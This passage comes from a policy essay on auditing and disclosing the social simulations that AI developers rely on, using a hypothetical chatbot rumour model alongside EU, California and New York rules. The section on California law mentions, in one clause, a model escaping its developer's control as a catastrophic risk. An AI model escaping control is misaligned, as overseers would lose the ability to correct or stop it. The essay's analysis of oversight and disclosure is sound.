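All these methods depend on a reviewer who is able and motivated to find faults. A reviewer chosen and paid by the company may go easy on it to get the next contract. A reviewer paid by campaigners has the opposite incentive and can present an absurd combination of inputs as a discovery. A regulator or an independent fund could appoint the reviewer and set a fee that doesn't depend on the outcome. The company would contribute the money but have no say in who is chosen. Paying a bonus for each reversal would encourage effort, but it would also encourage trivial findings unless a neutral party judged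 how plausible each one was.

Access matters as much as independence. The German bank supervisors had the authority to reject a model, but they couldn't see the interest rates that revealed the underreporting. A reviewer who gets only the company's report can question p, but needs a working model to search for combinations. Records of earlier runs would show whether the company had already found the reversal and moved away from it. The reviewer also needs the right to publish, because readers can't weigh unpublished objections, such as the economists' comments on Anthropic's model.

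Developers have recently promised outsiders more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could see unpublished runs and talk to the modellers, which outside readers cannot. They may also grow reluctant to embarrass people they see every day, so it matters who employs them and who can remove them.

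On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

As reported, neither the pledges nor the accord specifically mentions simulations of society. An embedded evaluator could ask to examine one, but would first have to know that it exists and that the company relies on it.

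State legislators have also considered outside audits, in Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405. The California bill, introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, so it deals more with who may audit than with what an audit must cover. An audit law covers a social simulation only if the auditor has to check something that depends on the simulation. If the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and the framework sets no limit on changes in public opinion or job losses, the auditor could approve the developer's conduct without examining the spread model.

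## Disclosure requirements

Replicators, reviewers and auditors can only use what a developer discloses. Most accounts of a simulation describe the finished model, but to detect tuning, a reader also needs to know how the team arrived at it.

### What a reader needs

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every parameter, with its source or the word "assumed" | Readers can tell measurements from guesses, and look up whether a source supports the number. |
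| Every configuration run, with its date and result | If eleven versions broke the 10% limit and the company published the twelfth, readers learn about the eleven. |
| Rejected scenarios, with reasons | Leaving out election years can settle the answer before anyone runs the model. |
| Who commissioned and paid for the work, and for which decision | Critics know which direction of error to look for first. |
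| Exact model version and full prompts | In a language-model population, even the layout of a persona can change the result. |
| All validation results, including failures | Matching one past rumour means little if the model failed to match four others. |
| The assumptions on which the conclusion turns | Readers with an hour to spare can check these and skip the rest. |

The dates matter because they show when the team stopped. Suppose the team tried persuasion rates of 3%, 2.8% and 2.6%, and stopped once the total fell below 10%. Without dates, a list of those rates sorted by size would look like an ordinary sensitivity analysis.

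The word "assumed" matters because a citation can support less than it seems to. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) labels its parameters unusually well. It simulates six AI companies that compete for customers over 40 months, partly through their benchmark scores. The simulated market grows by 3% a month, and the paper cites a forecast of 40% a year. A reader can check that the two figures roughly agree, since 1.03¹² is about 1.43. Customers' trust in published scores ranges from 0.25 to 0.85, and here the paper cites an interview study. That study supports only the idea that trust differs between people, so the paper marks the numbers as assumed, because most readers would otherwise take them for measurements.

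Dave and colleagues also rate each assumption behind their main result as calibrated, anchored (data or literature supports it in outline) or stipulated (the modellers chose it). They find that keeping test questions secret narrows the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widens it on three. They say this grouping depends partly on values they wrote by hand, and that four of the 13 benchmarks change groups if only customers with a strong need for safety are counted. They also mention two alternative settings for the simulated regulator that no reported run uses, and sceptics could try these because the code is public.

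### A specimen entry

For the chatbot company's most important parameter, an entry could look like this. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Persuasion rate: the chance that one contact persuades the listener |
| Value used | 2.6% |
| Source | Company experiment, in which 26 of 1,000 contacts persuaded the listener |
| Status | Measured among paid strangers; *assumed* to hold between friends |
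| Plausible range | 1.6% to 3.6%, which gives totals from almost nobody to about 54% of adults |
| Conclusion reverses at | 2.63% |
| Earlier values | 3%, from a published study; total 31% |
| Reason for change | Conversations in the published study were unusually long |
| Changed by, and when | Lead analyst, 12 March, after seeing the 31% |

The last three rows let a critic ask whether anyone would have raised the objection to the published study if it had given 2%. They don't prove that the team chose the value to suit itself, since the objection may be sound. The row on status shows a gap that readers wouldn't see from the citation alone, which is that the experiment didn't involve friends.

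An entry this detailed for each of several hundred parameters would be excessive. Developers need to give only the value, source and status of parameters that hardly affect the result.

### Existing formats and their gaps

The established format for agent-based models is ODD, which stands for overview, design concepts and details. Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and their latest full revision dates from 2020. Modellers describe the model under seven headings:

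- its purpose, and the real-world patterns it should reproduce
- the agents and other entities, with their properties
- the processes and the order in which they happen
- the design concepts, such as how agents learn or adapt
- the starting conditions
- outside data that the model reads in
- the rules in detail

The ODD protocol, a standard format for describing agent-based models, has a heading for the order of events, which is the kind of detail that made Axelrod's model of culture and its rebuilt version give different results. But ODD covers only the model, not the experiments people run with it. A company could complete all seven headings without mentioning who paid for the work, which scenarios it dropped or how many versions it abandoned. The format also predates the use of language models to simulate populations. Modellers could include their prompts under the heading for detailed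 rules, but only if they thought to do so.

Alongside their experiments, Ye and colleagues propose the Social Simulation Audit Card, which focuses on a simulation's conclusion. Researchers first state the claim and what would count as preserving it. They list the changes they will make to the simulation and classify each as relevant or irrelevant to the society they are modelling. Before looking at results, they register the alternatives, the models and the number of runs. They then report the effect sizes and give one of four verdicts.

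| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim survives the changes tested. |
| Scope-limited | It holds only under some social conditions. |
| Implementation-sensitive | It depends on choices that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of a persona. |
| Inconclusive | The tests don't settle it. |

The company could claim that the rumour stays under 10%, but it would have to state that this holds only for persuasion rates below 2.63%. That would be much better than reporting only the 8% figure.

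However, the people making the claim also decide which changes are relevant, which is hard to judge and affects the verdict. Ye and colleagues, for example, class the number of posts an agent sees as irrelevant, although real social networks differ in this respect. When the number turned out to matter, they wrote that the strength of the echo chamber depends on it, which is milder than calling the result implementation-sensitive. A company could use the same latitude to get a gentler verdict. The card also has no place to report funding, the sources of parameters or trial runs before registration.

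Luo and colleagues want developers to publish *simulation development and deployment reports*. In these, developers would explain who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that validation was sufficient. They would also state who should interpret the results and how earlier uses turned out, including failures. They would update the reports as new users adopted the simulation.

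Luo and colleagues also want an identified person or organisation to answer for every important choice, including who commissioned the simulation, which scenarios it used and who validated it. Otherwise, they argue, the developer, the commissioning party and the policymaker can each blame the others, and people harmed by a decision can't trace it to anyone they could challenge in court. They want those people to have a formal way to contest the simulation.

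They also insist that whoever commissions a simulation shouldn't control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. They had governments in mind, which often buy simulations from someone else. The rule is even more important for an AI developer, which may commission, build and use its own. In the chatbot case, an outside body would choose the past rumours for the test and publish the outcome whatever it was. This would stop the company from picking an easy test, though past rumours are still weak evidence about a new chatbot.

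Luo and colleagues' reports lack numerical detail, so a company could answer every question in them without giving a parameter value or mentioning a discarded run. The three formats complement each other fairly well because ODD describes the model, the card covers the claim and the report covers the people. A company that completed all three could still leave out rejected scenarios and runs made before registration.

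### What the EU code requires

No law or code examined here expressly requires developers to disclose the assumptions and failed runs of a social simulation. The EU's code of practice comes closest, and under it developers disclose to a regulator. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text, which lists simulations as an example of an evaluation method.

A developer that signs the code must give the European AI Office a *Model Report* by the time it puts a model on the market, although it can sometimes send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 working days later. The report has to contain:

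- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- assumptions and uncertainties about how the model would be used
- a description of the results of risk modelling
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and how the developer obtained and scored them
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

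The second item could be very useful because the chatbot company would have to state that its justification fails if the persuasion rate exceeds 2.63%. If a later study found a rate of 3%, the company would have to update the report. The safety margin should also allow for how accurate similar assessments have been, which nobody knows for forecasts of national opinion.

Whether the company must report unfavourable runs depends on how it classifies the simulation. If the simulation is an evaluation, the company must report *all* relevant results, which on a natural reading includes the unfavourable ones. If it is risk modelling, which the code defines as working out the pathways by which a harm might occur, the company only has to describe the results. A simulated town whose residents talk to the actual chatbot looks like an evaluation. The spread model looks more like risk modelling, because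 it reduces the chatbot to a few numbers and never runs it. Even for an evaluation, the company initially decides which results are relevant.

Random samples prevent a company from showing only its most convincing transcripts, but five is a small sample. If 2% of the simulated residents' replies are nonsense, five samples have about a 10% chance of including one, while a hundred would have an 87% chance. The AI Office can ask for more than five samples, for the key decisions in the risk assessment, and for a detailed description of the evaluations, which developers must keep for ten years. An official who suspected that the company had dropped an election scenario could therefore ask about it.

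The public gets much less information, because developers publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Every signatory must assess the risk of manipulation, but job losses are covered only under "economic security", one of the examples signatories are to consider when looking for further risks.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, and that the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the full text, including a warning that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

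### California and New York

California's governor approved the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). They must also publish summaries of those assessments when they release a new model.

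The law is unlikely to cover the chatbot simulation. MultiState (2025) describes catastrophic risks as incidents that injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law also limits them to particular dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. That definition doesn't include five million people believing a rumour about postal votes or five million losing their jobs.

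Where the law applies, it requires summaries but not parameter lists or failed runs. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's emergency office receives summaries of risk assessments for models that developers use internally, and it keeps those summaries confidential.

The same analysis lists two amendments that weaken the penalty for misleading statements. One exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably protect a team that sincerely prefers the more convenient of two studies. The other cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer above the law's $500 million threshold.

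New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The final version of the law follows California's approach and has similar gaps. Developers must register from November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, October 2026; Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026).

### Trade secrets, privacy and misuse

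Companies can object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and some simulation inputs do deserve protection, such as an unreleased model or detailed customer data. But a competitor gains little from learning that the company assumed ten contacts a week or rejected an election scenario. California lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. The same rule seems reasonable for simulations, though it is harder to apply when a developer buys its simulation, because the seller has secrets too. Luo and colleagues note that commercial products offering simulated audiences often rely on proprietary agents that outsiders cannot inspect.

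Privacy can be a good reason not to release conversations or personas. A persona that combines a real survey respondent's age, job, religion and past votes could identify that person even without a name. A developer can instead publish totals and give approved researchers secure access to the conversations and personas. Privacy is not a reason to withhold the parameters, the sources of funding or the results of discarded runs.

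The most serious objection is misuse. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulated crowd at a large event, which could help planners evacuate people or help an attacker cause the most harm. Similarly, a manipulation campaign could use an accurate model of persuasion to test thousands of messages in private and find the people most likely to pass them on. In the spread model with unequal contacts, starting the rumour with the best-connected people made it reach more of the country.

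The danger comes mainly from disclosing which messages work, whom to target and which countermeasures fail. A manipulator learns much less from the source of the persuasion rate or the number of runs above the limit. The objection also assumes that the model is accurate. If the company says its simulation is too powerful to publish, it should be able to show someone the validation results behind that claim. An unvalidated model gives little reliable help to manipulators and little support for a release.

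### Full details for the regulator, a summary for the public

The usual reply to all three objections is to give everything to a regulator and a summary to the public. The EU code works roughly this way. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security law, and must protect trade secrets.

This deals well with secrecy and misuse, but it relies on the regulator having the time and skill to check. When the code appeared in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them, constantly facing urgent deadlines. The experts wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Officials would also need to compare different companies' models, instead of examining each one separately as the German bank supervisors did.

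Readers of the summary also can't tell whether it is faithful to the full report. Rules could fix its minimum contents instead of leaving the choice to the company. For the chatbot, four sentences would do:

> The company paid for and ran this simulation. It tried twelve versions, and in eleven the rumour reached more than 10% of adults. In the published version, it reached 8%, a result that holds only if fewer than 2.63% of contacts persuade the listener. The company's own experiment is consistent with a persuasion rate anywhere from 1.6% to 3.6%.

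Nothing in this disclosure would help a competitor, identify a user or help a manipulator choose targets. The regulator could confirm that it matches the full report. The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, so that a court or later inquiry could check whether anyone had altered it.

The two-tier system should also apply to campaign groups, at least when they ask a regulator to act on a simulation. They rarely have trade secrets, so most could publish everything.

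### When disclosure doesn't inform anyone

A company can disclose so much that readers miss the parameters that matter. Only a few of CovidSim's many parameters had much effect on its results, and the same is probably true of most large simulations. A chatbot company could honestly list 400 parameters and still make an influential one, such as the persuasion rate, hard to find. Ranking the parameters by their effect on the result would prevent this, provided someone outside the company checks the ranking.

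For a regulator with limited time, it makes more sense to check the sources for the few most influential parameters every time and sample the rest than to rely on a random sample alone. If the company has given a misleading source for 40 of the 400 parameters, checking 20 at random has almost a 90% chance of finding at least one. But the chance is only 5% if the persuasion rate is the only parameter with a misleading source.

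Headlines may omit even a clear caveat. "About 8%, if fewer than 2.63% of contacts persuade the listener" can become "Company study finds chatbot safe", and a campaign group's "64%, if the persuasion rate is 4%" can just as easily become "Chatbot could mislead most voters". The condition then appears only in a report that few people open, yet its publisher can truthfully claim to have disclosed it.

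Developers and campaigners can make the caveat harder to drop by leading with the range instead of a single estimate. The company's announcement could say that the rumour might reach from almost nobody to 54% of adults. Journalists may still quote only one end, so the same sentence should add that about half of the plausible persuasion rates break the limit.
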